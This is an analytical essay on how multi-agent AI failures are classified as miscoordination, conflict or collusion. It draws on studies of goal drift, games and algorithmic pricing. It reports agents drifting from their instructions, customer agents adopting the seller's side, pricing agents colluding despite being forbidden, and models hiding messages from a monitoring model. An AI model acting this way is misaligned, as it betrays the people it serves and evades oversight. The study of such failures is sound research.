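In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming requests and an instruction that favoured one value over another. In one test, the instruction was to save time by reusing an earlier login check for sensitive operations, while the code included comments in favour of better security. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the instruction in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, there was little drift.

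These experiments measure changes in behaviour, which are not always changes in goals. Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents drift more readily towards values they hold strongly, such as security. If so, GPT-5 mini may have valued security more than its instructed goal from the start, but followed the instruction until it had read enough arguments against it. A label based on the instruction would then have been wrong even before the behaviour changed.

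Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that drift from the user's goal levelled off instead of growing. They measured drift at each turn of a conversation as the gap between a model's probabilities for possible next words and those of GPT-4.1, their reference for behaviour that fits the goal. They then fitted the change in this gap from one turn to the next as a + bD, where D is the current gap. If b is negative, large gaps tend to shrink, and the gap settles around −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B this level was 20.4, and reminders of the goal lowered it to 17.6.

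A gap that stays the same size helps classification, because a label that is right early is more likely to remain right. But the conversations lasted only about eight to ten turns. Random variation around a fixed average would also make b negative, because an unusually high value tends to precede a lower one. The result is therefore evidence against runaway drift in short conversations, but only weak evidence that anything pulls a model back to its goal.

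*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives projections for teams of agents based on simulated workflows, including a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%. These figures carry little weight because they were not measured on running agents.

### When an agent takes the other side

Drift can also bring agents' goals closer together. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between agents with different principals, mostly between a customer's agent and a seller's. In some, an agent abandoned its role and began to talk or decide like its partner, typically after seven or more turns. The rate ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the type of transaction, and was higher for customer agents than for seller agents. Requiring structured replies reduced it to 9%.

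If a customer's agent really adopts the hotel's goal, the two agents' interests no longer conflict. An expensive booking would suit both, so classifying the outcome by their goals would show no failure, even though the customer has overpaid. Counting completed deals would not reveal the problem either, since about 93% of the conversations ended in one. However, Shekkizhar and colleagues used a language model to look for words and decisions that did not fit an agent's role. Some of these agents may have been confused about which side they were on without acquiring a new goal.

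None of these studies was designed to test the incentive classification. They show that an agent's behaviour can change enough to alter a label, and that several recent models behave consistently under considerable pressure. How often labels change in groups of agents remains unknown.

### New prompts and new models

Agents don't always adopt a new goal when their prompt changes. Menon and colleagues had agents maximise profits for 15 quarters, then rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits, although the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers was good at switching. Agents almost always followed one goal or the other completely.

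The research firm could have the same problem if it rewrote the checker's prompt to restore the original goal. The agents' assigned goals would again put them in a common-interest setting, but the checker might keep withholding answers.

There is less evidence about training, because Arike and colleagues studied only goals given in prompts, and the later experiments did not follow a goal through training either. One clue is that GPT-5 mini came to break an instruction that Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke, though both saw the same comments in the code. A firm that swaps one model for another could therefore change how its agents' goals relate without changing their instructions. But it would know when it made the swap, so it could repeat the assessment.

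### Can a group have a goal of its own?

Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing a goal to anything, including a group, only if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. It may be unreasonable to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but attributing that goal to the colony predicts its behaviour very well. In their AI example, each moderation bot on a social network only tries to increase engagement or filter out unwanted content, but together the bots subtly and systematically shift users' political views.

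This example is hard to place in any of the three categories. The bots have not failed to cooperate, so it is neither miscoordination nor conflict. It isn't clearly collusion either, because the network's owner may have wanted the bots to work together. An investigator could treat the whole group as one agent with a harmful goal, but then there would be no second agent's goal to compare with it.

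For now, this objection rests on hypothetical cases. Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of emergent agency speculative, and it is their only chapter on a failure or risk factor without a case study. They knew of no example of a group goal among advanced AI agents. The attack on Hugging Face is not a clear example either, since most of the agents whose reasoning the investigators examined individually wanted to learn about the scorer. Hammond and colleagues list emergent agency as a risk factor, so they don't claim that their three categories capture it.

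In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure such changes. They define goal drift as the divergence between a group's initial objectives and its behaviour after extended interaction. They expect slight differences in rewards or training data to push a group of agents that nominally share an objective towards new ones, such as agreeing with one another or avoiding the appearance of conflict. The measure is part of a three-level classification of risks that they describe as conceptual and preliminary, and they leave experiments to future work.

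They don't give a formula, and writing one would be difficult because an objective can't be compared directly with behaviour. Someone would first have to work out how a group that still had its original objective would behave. Arike and colleagues solved this problem for single agents by running them without pressure. A similar comparison for a group would also have to separate changed objectives from accumulated mistakes.

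An assessor needs to know how far apart the agents' goals are, because even a perfect measure of how far the group has moved from where it started would not determine the label. If both agents at the research firm came to care only about avoiding doubtful answers, the group would have moved a long way, but the agents would still have identical goals, so a missed handover would still be miscoordination. If only the checker drifted, and only just past d = 1/3, the group would have moved much less, but the label would change.

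### Are the principals' incentives more stable?

A defender of the classification could reply that it should be based on what the principals reward. Like assigned goals, rewards can be known before the agents start work, and they need not change when the agents' goals drift. If the research firm rewards both agents for each correct answer they send out, both missed handovers count as miscoordination.

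This label would wrongly suggest the same remedy for both, since automatic messages help only in the first hour. Agents can also depart from their incentives, as well as their instructions. Shekkizhar and colleagues wrote each agent's payoffs into its prompt and told it to maximise them. The payoffs stayed the same throughout, but some customer agents took on the seller's role. Sometimes the incentives are less stable than the instructions. When Menon and colleagues reversed the instructions, some agents continued exactly as before.

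The reply is more convincing over months than over hours. Customers and hotels will still disagree about prices after one customer's agent has become confused, and a customer who keeps overpaying has a reason to replace the agent. An assessor can therefore use the principals' incentives to judge which conflicts are likely to recur, but still has to test the agents to find out how they will behave during a particular task.

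### Labelling episodes instead of systems

Another reply is to label each episode separately. A team can then be labeled as miscoordinating in the first hour and in conflict in the third without contradiction. Hammond and colleagues already define conflict as a type of outcome rather than a permanent feature of a system.

This largely answers the objection for someone investigating a past failure, as long as the goals stayed the same during the episode. Menon and colleagues' reversal test suggests that they often do, since mixtures of the two goals were rare. The steady rise in violations that Saebo and colleagues observed could also reflect sudden changes, because an average over ten runs can rise gradually if the agent switches abruptly at different times in different runs.

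Some failures will still begin before the agents' goals change and continue afterward. If the answer from the first hour is still in the folder in the third hour, a single failure has gone from miscoordination to conflict. The investigator can divide it into two episodes or choose one label, but the definitions include no rule for deciding between these options.

Before deployment, an assessor has no episodes to label and has to predict them. Suppose the research firm tests its agents 100 times and finds that the checker has drifted past the threshold by the third hour in 20 runs. The assessor can expect missed handovers to be miscoordination at first and, by the third hour, conflict in about a fifth of runs, and has to prepare for both.

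That estimate requires tests about as long as the real task. An assessor who stopped after the first request in Saebo and colleagues' login test would have seen GPT-5 mini follow its instruction. Menon and colleagues recommend long simulations before deployment, and their takeover results suggest that the simulations should include work by other agents, especially weaker ones. The amount of testing therefore grows with the length of the task and the number of possible partners.

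An assessor who can't run such tests could look for safeguards that work under either label. For example, the research firm could automatically send a human reviewer any answer that stays in the folder for more than ten minutes. This would help the client in both the first hour and the third, whatever the checker's goal was.

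## What if the agents' interests are partly shared and partly opposed?

An investigator who knows that both agents' goals stayed fixed, and what those goals were, can still have trouble classifying a failure as miscoordination or conflict. The classification depends on whether the agents have the same goal, but in real interactions, agents rarely want exactly the same thing or exactly opposite things.

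Mixed interests are central to Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980). According to the committee for the economics Nobel Prize (2005), Schelling turned attention away from games such as chess, where the players' interests are completely opposed, and emphasised that almost all decisions involving several people mix conflicting and common interests. Hammond and colleagues agree and expect the same of AI agents, because agents that serve their users faithfully will reproduce the mix of cooperation and competition among those users.

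The paper doesn't mention an awkward consequence for its own classification. If "the same goal" means that the agents rank all outcomes identically, almost no failures count as miscoordination, and nearly every case where people wanted the agents to cooperate and they didn't counts as conflict.

### How much is left for miscoordination?

Two agents are unlikely to rank every outcome identically by chance. When each agent chooses between two actions, there are four possible outcomes, which each agent can rank in 24 different orders without ties. If both agents ranked them at random, they would agree completely in 1 case out of 24, disagree completely in 1, and partly agree in the other 22. With ten outcomes, the chance of complete agreement is less than one in three million.

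A symmetric game of this size without ties can never be a common-interest setting, even if both agents have the same favourite outcome and an obvious way to reach it. In a symmetric game, swapping the agents' actions swaps their payoffs. If one outcome where the agents choose different actions gives payoffs of (4, 0), the swapped outcome gives (0, 4), so the agents rank these two outcomes in opposite orders.

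Agents' goals are not random. The claim that nearly all interactions are mixed-motive is also more plausible for kinds of situation than for individual encounters. A company that runs many agents on one job can produce a huge number of common-interest encounters of a single kind. Hammond and colleagues themselves remarked in 2025 that there were not yet large numbers of mixed-motive interactions involving AI systems. Miscoordination could therefore be a frequent failure even if few kinds of situation are common-interest. This reply will weaken as more agents act for different people.

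### A tiny change in the payoffs

The border between the categories causes problems even in simple cases. Suppose two firms' agents must each pick a format for exchanging invoices, without communicating. If they pick the same format, each firm gains 2. If they don't, the invoices fail and neither firm gains anything. Each firm also saves a small amount, e, if both agents pick the format it already uses.

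| | Second agent picks format A | Second agent picks format B |
|---|---|---|
| First agent picks format A | 2 + e, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First agent picks format B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 + e |

If e is zero, the agents rank the outcomes identically, and a mismatch is miscoordination. If e is above zero, however small, the first agent prefers A and the second prefers B. Both would still rather match on either format than mismatch, so a mismatch is off the Pareto frontier in a mixed-motive setting, which makes it conflict under the strict definitions.

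The failure itself hardly changes when e is small. Game theorists often analyse such cases by looking for an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. In the equilibrium where both agents randomise, each picks its own firm's format with probability (2 + e)/(4 + e), and they match with probability 4(2 + e)/(4 + e)². They mismatch 50% of the time if e is zero and 50.0003% of the time if e is 0.01. The mismatch rate rises noticeably only for larger values, reaching 52% when e is 1 and 68% when e is 6.

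The remedy is also much the same when e is small. One agent can announce its choice, and the other will follow because 2 is better than nothing. But as e grows, each agent has more reason to announce first. If e is 6, the announcer's firm gets 8 and the follower's gets 2, so both agents might announce at once and refuse to back down.

The interests of the searcher and the checker at the research firm could diverge somewhat before the label changed, because both liked the same single outcome best. Even a slight divergence would change the label for the invoice agents, because two outcomes tie for best. Such ties also make it hard to coordinate without communicating, so the label is least stable in the purest cases of miscoordination.

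### Splitting a game into a shared and an opposed part

The shared and opposed parts of the agents' interests can also be calculated. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, split two-player games into a cooperative and a competitive component. If an outcome pays the first agent A and the second agent B, the cooperative component gives each agent (A + B)/2. The competitive component gives the first agent (A − B)/2 and the second agent (B − A)/2. Adding the two components restores the original payoffs. As *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) notes, every two-player game has exactly one such split.

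When e is 1, the invoice game has the same payoffs as Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events.

| Outcome | Original payoffs | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pick format A | 3, 2 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Both pick format B | 2, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| The formats differ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

For any e, the shared part of a match is 2 + e/2 and the opposed part is e/2 in one direction or the other. The opposed part therefore shrinks smoothly to zero as e does, while the labels change suddenly.

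*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* also uses the split to calculate what each side should get. Each side receives the best result available in the shared part, plus or minus what it could secure in the opposed part. In the invoice game these amounts are 2.5 and 0, so each firm should get 2.5, and the firm whose format wins would pay the other 0.5.

Splitting payoffs into shared and opposed parts only makes sense if the payoffs are in a common currency that the agents can pay each other, which is why Kalai and Kalai restrict their theory to games with transferable utility. Payoffs that only represent an agent's preferences have no natural unit. If we multiply the second agent's payoffs by ten when e is zero, each match pays (2, 20). The shared part of a match is then 11 for each agent, and the opposed part is −9 for the first and 9 for the second, although the agents still agree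 about everything.

This is a minor problem for firms that count their gains in pounds. But if one coding agent wants a program to run fast and another wants it to be easy to read, nobody can say how many units of speed equal one unit of readability. The categories used by Hammond and colleagues avoid this problem because neither the agents' rankings nor the Pareto frontier depends on the units. However, the categories handle tiny disagreements badly, which the split handles well.

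### What happens when people sort real risks by game?

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests by matching risks to six standard games. They started with 1,612 entries from the AI Risk Repository. GPT-5.1 classified 604 of these (37.5%) as involving genuine strategic interaction between several actors. It then marked every game that could plausibly describe each of these risks, an average of 3.01 per risk.

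Some risks matched games of both miscoordination and conflict. GPT-5.1 matched 258 of the 604 risks to a pure coordination game, in which both sides only want to make the same choice, and 501 to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as the fishing example. At least 155 risks must therefore have matched both games.

However, this is limited evidence that real failures are ambiguous. Cobben and colleagues had told GPT-5.1 to "be generous about game fit", which inflates the number of matches. The entries are also general descriptions of risks and may leave open what each party wants. "Companies release unsafe systems", for instance, could describe a race that each company hopes to win or a failure to agree on a standard that all of them would welcome, though each actual case might fit only one game.

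GPT-5.1 then wrote a scenario for each pair of risk and game, and scored each one for realism and how clearly it fitted the intended game. Cobben and colleagues kept the 1,535 scenarios with high scores on both. Two members of their team read 30 of these without seeing the payoffs, and gave the same label to 26. This is a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

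People can therefore recognise incentives reliably when a text spells them out. But GPT-5.1 wrote each of these scenarios to fit a single game, and the filter was meant to remove any that readers could mistake for a different game. The result does not show that two investigators would agree about a real incident.

### How often did the models fail in each game?

Cobben and colleagues gave the scenarios to 15 language models, most of them from 2025. Each model advised both sides, without knowing what it had recommended to the other. The researchers counted the result as a success if the two choices together produced the highest possible total payoff.

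| Game | Situation | Scenarios | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each side gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both lose if both defect | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | Each side wants the other to give way, and the result is disastrous if neither does | 379 | 77% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both sides want to match but prefer different options | 141 | 47% |
| Stag Hunt | Taking a risk together pays best, but taking it alone pays worst | 317 | 57% |
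| Coordination | Both sides want to match and don't mind which option they match on | 180 | 80% |
| No Conflict | The same option is best for both sides, whatever the other does | 28 | 100% |

The most useful comparison is between Coordination and Battle of the Sexes, which differ in the same way as the invoice game with e at zero and e above zero. In both, players choosing by coin toss would match about half the time. The models matched much more often than that in Coordination but slightly less often in Battle of the Sexes, partly because they tended to insist on the option their own side preferred. When Cobben and colleagues combined the choices of different models, success rose by 6 points in Battle of the Sexes, because the models no longer insisted to the same degree, and fell by about 8 points in Coordination.

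So a difference in preferences that is large enough to appear in the story changes both how often agents fail and why. This supports Hammond and colleagues' decision to separate the two kinds of failure, but it doesn't justify changing the label when e is 0.01. The gap in success rates may exaggerate the effect of preferences, because models often solved Coordination by picking whichever option came first. Putting the options in random order lowered their success rate by 10.5 points in a version that showed the payoffs.

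The results also fit a prediction by Hammond and colleagues, who expect more capable models to miscoordinate less but warn that conflict could get worse because it comes from the agents' incentives. In Coordination, the ten models from the Claude 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 families all succeeded at least 81% of the time. GPT-4o, two Llama models and two fairly small Qwen models succeeded only 50–78% of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, GPT-4o and both Llama models did better than nine of those ten models. This evidence is only suggestive, since the models differ in much more than capability, but someone who ignored incentives would miss the pattern.

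Incentives also affected which remedies worked. In another experiment with six models, Cobben and colleagues added text to the scenarios, such as a message from the other side promising to cooperate or news that it had signed a binding contract to do so. Both additions raised the overall success rate. But in Chicken, models that learned the other side would give way often refused to give way themselves. Disastrous outcomes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts.

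These findings support sorting failures by incentives, but not necessarily into Hammond and colleagues' categories. Under their strict definitions, failures in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Battle of the Sexes and Stag Hunt all count as conflict, yet success ranged from 47% to 77% across these games. Cobben and colleagues instead listed Battle of the Sexes and Stag Hunt under "aligned incentives", so the two groupings classify 458 of the 1,535 scenarios (30%) differently, even though every payoff is known.

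Outcomes also depended heavily on the model and on how the game was presented. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 98% of scenarios and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%, although both faced the same payoffs. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the numbers, both sides defected in about 91% of cases. We therefore can't tell how likely a failure is from the payoffs alone, without knowing the models and the context.

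### Agents that disagree about what is fair

Agents with different interests can also fail because they have incompatible ideas of how to cooperate. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that different principals train separately. Suppose two such agents each choose option A or option B. If both choose A, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose B, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. There are several reasonable principles for choosing between the options.

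| Principle | What it recommends | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Make the total as large as possible | Always A | 4, 1 |
| Make the worse-off agent as well off as possible | Always B | 2, 2 |
| Make the product of the two payoffs as large as possible | Let a coin that both can see decide | 3, 1.5 |

If the two agents' developers chose different principles, one agent will pick A and the other B, and both will get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. Each agent is following an impartial rule and neither benefits from the mismatch, so neither has to be selfish for this to happen.

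Battle of the Sexes, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 2, 3, is less of a problem in theory because the two agents' positions are symmetric. Every impartial principle therefore allows them to toss a shared coin, which gives each agent 2.5 on average. In the lopsided game, different impartial principles lead to different choices.

To test this, Stastny and colleagues trained simple agents in four small games and then paired agents from separate training runs. Two of the games had one obvious way to cooperate, and the newly paired agents usually cooperated in them. One of these was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, often used as the standard example of conflicting interests. The other two games had several defensible ways to cooperate. In those, performance fell slightly when both agents had learned the same principle and sharply when they had learned different ones.

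In one game, an agent that had learned to punish cheating made matters worse by also punishing partners that were only following a different idea of fairness. Stastny and colleagues therefore designed agents that accept several principles of fairness. If such an agent notices that its partner is following another principle it accepts, it picks again from its accepted principles instead of punishing the partner. Pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only when they had no accepted principle in common.

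An agent flexible enough to accept two principles will end up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on, even if that principle favours the partner. This danger is a good reason to call the failure conflict, because agents with identical goals would lose nothing by giving way.

But the failure also has much in common with miscoordination, since both agents want to cooperate but choose incompatible ways of doing it. Hammond and colleagues cite the study when discussing both categories. Calling it conflict groups it with the overfished lake, where it is clear how to cooperate but each agent is tempted not to. Penalties for overfishing might solve that problem, but penalising an agent for having a different idea of fairness is the mistake the punishing agents made.

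The experiments used simple games, and the agents knew each other's payoffs, which Stastny and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic. The results show that this failure can occur without any temptation to cheat, but not how often it occurs among deployed AI agents.

### Does "approximately" solve the problem?

Hammond and colleagues could reply that the strict reading is unfair. Their report describes miscoordination as a failure among agents with "(approximately) the same objectives", and adds that it can occur wherever agents have substantial common interests. The invoice agents would then stay in the same category when e is 0.01, and the miscoordination category would no longer be almost empty.

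However, the report doesn't specify how close the goals have to be. If substantial common interest were enough, Battle of the Sexes would count as miscoordination, as would many other failures that the strict definition classifies as conflict. Cobben and colleagues' grouping shows that researchers can disagree about this in practice.

An assessor could make "approximately" more precise by comparing what an agent could gain by getting its way with what it would lose if cooperation failed. In the invoice game, an agent gains e if the other gives way and loses 2 if it gives way itself but they still mismatch. The ratio is e/2, which is 0.005 when e is 0.01, 0.5 in Battle of the Sexes and 3 when e is 6. Changing the units doesn't affect the ratio, since both numbers come from the same agent's payoffs. The assessor could then treat two agents as having the same goal if the ratio is below, say,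 0.1 for both.

Any such threshold is arbitrary, but misclassifying a case near it would do little harm, because cases on either side would call for similar remedies. Deciding which outcomes to include when comparing the agents' interests is a bigger problem. Hammond and colleagues' two cars with different owners count as having nearly identical goals because a collision would be bad for both, but almost any two agents would both want to avoid some disaster.

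To judge whether two agents' goals are approximately the same, an assessor first has to decide which outcomes are realistically at stake. One measure of this similarity is the correlation between the agents' payoffs across all outcomes, which is 1 if the payoffs rise and fall together perfectly and −1 if one always falls as the other rises, whatever the units. For the four outcomes in the fishing table, the correlation is −0.6. Adding a fifth outcome, in which the boats collide and sink and each agent's payoff is −10, raises it to 0.87, although both agents are just as tempted to take too many fish as before.

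### Measuring alignment by degree

Another reply is to replace the sharp border with a measure of how far the agents' interests agree. Hammond himself took this approach with Sourbut and Wood. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* treats alignment and capability as matters of degree. It shows that good outcomes require both, that the two together are enough, and how to infer the measures from data.

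Such measures would describe the invoice agents better than a single label. If e is 0.01, the agents are almost perfectly aligned, so frequent mismatches mean they are bad at finding a common choice or have no way to communicate. If e is 6, the same number of mismatches could also result from each agent holding out for its own format. An assessor could record that both problems contributed, whereas the classification requires choosing one of two categories.

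The approach is still some way from practical use. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood acknowledge that applying it would require better ways of inferring the measures from data. Their model also has exactly one agent for each principal, and the principals take no actions of their own.

A measure of alignment would also not be enough to predict what will go wrong. The correlation between the payoffs is about 0.85 in Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), but −0.6 in the original fishing game, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet the models that Cobben and colleagues tested succeeded 47% of the time in both types of game. In Battle of the Sexes, they mostly failed by insisting on different options, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma by defecting when they could have cooperated. To choose a remedy, an assessor would need to know what the agents disagree about as well as how much.

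## Is collusion the same kind of category as the other two?

Hammond and colleagues describe all three categories as based on the agents' incentives, although they add that the intended behaviour of the system also matters. The objection is that, by their own definitions, incentives define only miscoordination and conflict. An investigator can tell those two apart by comparing the agents' goals, but to identify collusion, the investigator has to ask what people wanted the system to do.

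In the fishing example, the two agents on the lake got their best joint result when both took little. But then fewer fish also reach the market, and buyers pay more. A fisheries officer would welcome the agents' restraint because it protects the stock, whereas a competition authority might see two rival sellers restricting supply. The two could agree about what each agent did and what it was pursuing, and still disagree about whether this was a success or collusion.

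The officer and the competition authority would disagree about the other categories too. If both agents took a lot, the officer would call it conflict, while the authority would see ordinary competition and no failure.

Hammond and colleagues write of settings where "we do not want agents cooperating", but "we" can mean different people. A developer that trains one model to attack another owns both and loses if they secretly cooperate, so it has strong reason to look for collusion. When two shops' pricing agents keep prices high, both owners gain and the customers, who cannot inspect the agents, lose.

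Colluding agents need not be rivals. They may have identical goals, in which case Hammond and colleagues call them jointly misaligned, or goals that only overlap.

### One high price under three definitions

People use "collusion" for at least three things, even when they discuss only prices. It can mean an agreement or intention to cooperate, a strategy that keeps prices high by punishing anyone who cuts them, or simply a price above the competitive level. The competitive level here is the price sellers reach when each does the best it can for itself in a single period.

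Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and an agent at each sets a high or a low price every day. The profits are the same as in the fishing table. Each station earns 3 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If only one price is low, that station earns 4 and the other earns 0. The competitive result is for both to charge the low price, but both agents have charged the high price every day for a year. There are several ways this could have happened:

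- The owners agreed on the high price by phone, and each told its agent to charge it whatever the other station did.
- The owners never spoke, but each agent learned to charge the high price if the two prices matched the day before and the low price if they differed.
- Each agent tried the low price only a few times, always on days when the other station's price was also low. It recorded a profit of 1 for the low price and 3 for the high price, and stopped experimenting.

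The learned rule in the second case makes undercutting unprofitable. An agent that cuts its price earns 4 instead of 3 that day. Because the two prices differed, both agents charge the low price the next day, and the agent that undercut earns 1 instead of 3. Both then return to the high price. If the agent values tomorrow's profit at δ times today's, undercutting gains it 1 and loses it 2δ, so it will not undercut as long as δ is above 1/2.

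In the third case, undercutting would be profitable, but neither agent has ever found out that it would earn 4.

| How the high price arose | Agreement | Punishment of price cuts | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owners agreed on it | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agents learned to react to price cuts | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agents stopped experimenting too early | No | No | Yes |

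Drivers pay the same in every row, so an investigator with only the price records could not tell the rows apart. To test whether the agents had learned to punish price cuts, the investigator could make one station charge the low price for a day. If they had, the other station would cut its price the next day and then raise it again. Otherwise, it would keep charging the high price.

Hammond and colleagues require only unwanted cooperation for collusion, because intent is hard to ascribe to simple programs. The first two cases clearly involve such cooperation. The third is harder to classify because neither agent takes the other into account. Hammond and colleagues regard correlated decisions as necessary but not sufficient for agents to work together, so it remains unclear whether this case counts as collusion.

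### Do algorithms learn to punish price cuts?

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple programs would learn such a strategy by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each situation. After every period, it replaces one estimate Q with (1 − α)Q + α(π + δM), where π is the profit it has just earned, M is its highest estimate for its new situation, α sets how fast it learns, and δ is again the weight on future profit.

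In the main experiments, two identical firms each chose among 15 prices, and each program remembered both firms' prices from the previous period. Each program therefore kept 3,375 estimates, one for each of the 15 prices in each of 225 possible situations. The programs began with random prices and gradually shifted to the prices with the highest estimates in their tables. They could not exchange messages, and nobody told them to collude.

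Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. A session usually ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. They calculated the profit gain, (π − πN)/(πM − πN), where π is now the average profit per firm, πN the competitive profit and πM the profit if both firms priced as a single monopoly. A gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. For the petrol stations, with a competitive profit of 1 and a monopoly profit of 3, an average profit of 2.7 would be a gain of 0.85.

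The average gain was between 70% and 90% for all the combinations of learning and experimentation rates tested. With three or four firms, the gains were smaller but still substantial.

Calvano and colleagues argue that economists reserve "collusion" for a scheme of rewards and punishments, so high prices alone would not qualify. They found such a scheme between pricing programs. When one program cut its price, its rival punished it for a limited time, and prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. In about half of the sessions they examined most closely, each program's strategy was an exact best response to the other's. On average, a program lost only about 0.2% by not responding perfectly.

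The programs' response to changes in δ, the weight they give to future profits, also mostly supports this account. Punishment deters a program only if future profits count in its decisions, and when Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. Up to about 12 of those 16 points could have come from rounding, because the exact competitive price was not among the 15 available.

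The programs learned slowly. With mid-range settings, a session took about 850,000 periods on average to settle, or roughly 590 days at one price change a minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, but Calvano and colleagues treat the time scale as an open issue. Their experiment is good evidence that programs can learn to punish price cuts without any agreement, but weaker evidence that firms' software does so in practice.

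### High prices from poor learning

Calvano and colleagues contrast their results with those of Waltman and Kaymak (2008), whose Q-learning programs chose how much to produce. These programs restricted output, which raises prices, and Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion. But the programs restricted output even more when they had no memory and ignored the future. Programs without memory cannot punish anyone, so these may have failed to learn their own best strategy.

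Abada and Lambin (2023) similarly argue that the seemingly collusive prices set by pricing algorithms result from poor exploration. This happened to the petrol stations whose agents stopped experimenting. According to Hammond and colleagues, Abada and Lambin reduced the problem by enforcing decentralised learning or intervening while the algorithms learned.

Poor exploration is unlikely to explain all of Calvano and colleagues' results. The programs' profit gains tended to be largest when they explored extensively and learned slowly, although taking either too far eventually lowered the gains. The programs also played best responses more often when they explored more. But when the researchers reduced δ below 0.35, the profit gain rose slightly, although punishment should matter even less to programs that give future profits so little weight. The researchers believe that a lower δ disrupted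 the learning itself. Even in their simulations, some of the excess profit may have come from poor learning rather than from punishment.

The difference matters for remedies. More experimentation would help with the petrol agents that had overlooked the profit from undercutting, since one of them would soon find it. It could make collusion worse among agents that are still learning how to punish price cuts.

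A price can also be high without benefiting any seller. Hammond and colleagues describe how two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million. That price was far above the competitive level, but few people would call the bots' behavior collusion.

### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to the stations' margins. They did not know which stations had adopted the software or when, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in the kinds of pricing behaviour that suggest an algorithm. Because stations that choose to adopt software may also differ from others in ways that affect their profits, the researchers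 used adoption by a station's headquarters to predict whether the station would adopt.

Assad and colleagues reported in their December 2020 working paper that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Where there were two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations predict demand, we would expect margins to rise also at monopoly stations and at single adopters in a pair.

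Hammond and colleagues put the effect at 28% in markets with two stations and 9% in all markets with competition. Both figures come from the 2020 working paper, not the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024. They are increases in stations' margins over the wholesale price, not in the price drivers paid. If a station's margin of 8 cents a litre rose by 28%, its price would rise by about 2 cents.

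Hammond and colleagues conclude that the results "strongly suggest" the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, write more cautiously in an article with the same main title that the software "may have softened competition". Their caution is justified, because higher margins could come from punishment or from algorithms that had not learned to undercut each other. Clark and Ershov also discuss the possibility that the software's supplier acts as a hub that coordinates the firms using it. The evidence for collusion is fairly strong under the definition based on price and much weaker under the one based on punishment, and it does little to show whether anyone agreed to anything.

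### Pricing agents that can talk

Language models can exchange messages in ordinary language, so agents built on them can make actual agreements. Rose and colleagues cite Fish and colleagues (2025), who found that pricing agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. By Calvano and colleagues' standard, such prices would count as collusion only if the agents also maintained them through rewards and punishments.

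Instructions may not prevent collusion. According to Rose and colleagues' summary of *Institutional AI*, the study of simulated markets, forbidding agents to collude was not enough to stop them when they were under pressure to optimise. This differs from the petrol station case, where the owners were happy to earn more, because these agents had been explicitly told not to collude.

Agents can hide an agreement from an auditor who reads their messages. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Motwani and colleagues (2024) in which one model tried to hide a message in innocent-looking text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 got messages through undetected 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5 and none for GPT-2. These models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but the increase suggests that the ability improves with general capability.

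### How the law treats intent and outcome

Under competition law, collusion usually requires some form of agreement. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices between firms whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. An agreement to fix prices can break these rules even if prices don't rise, whereas a high price alone doesn't break them.

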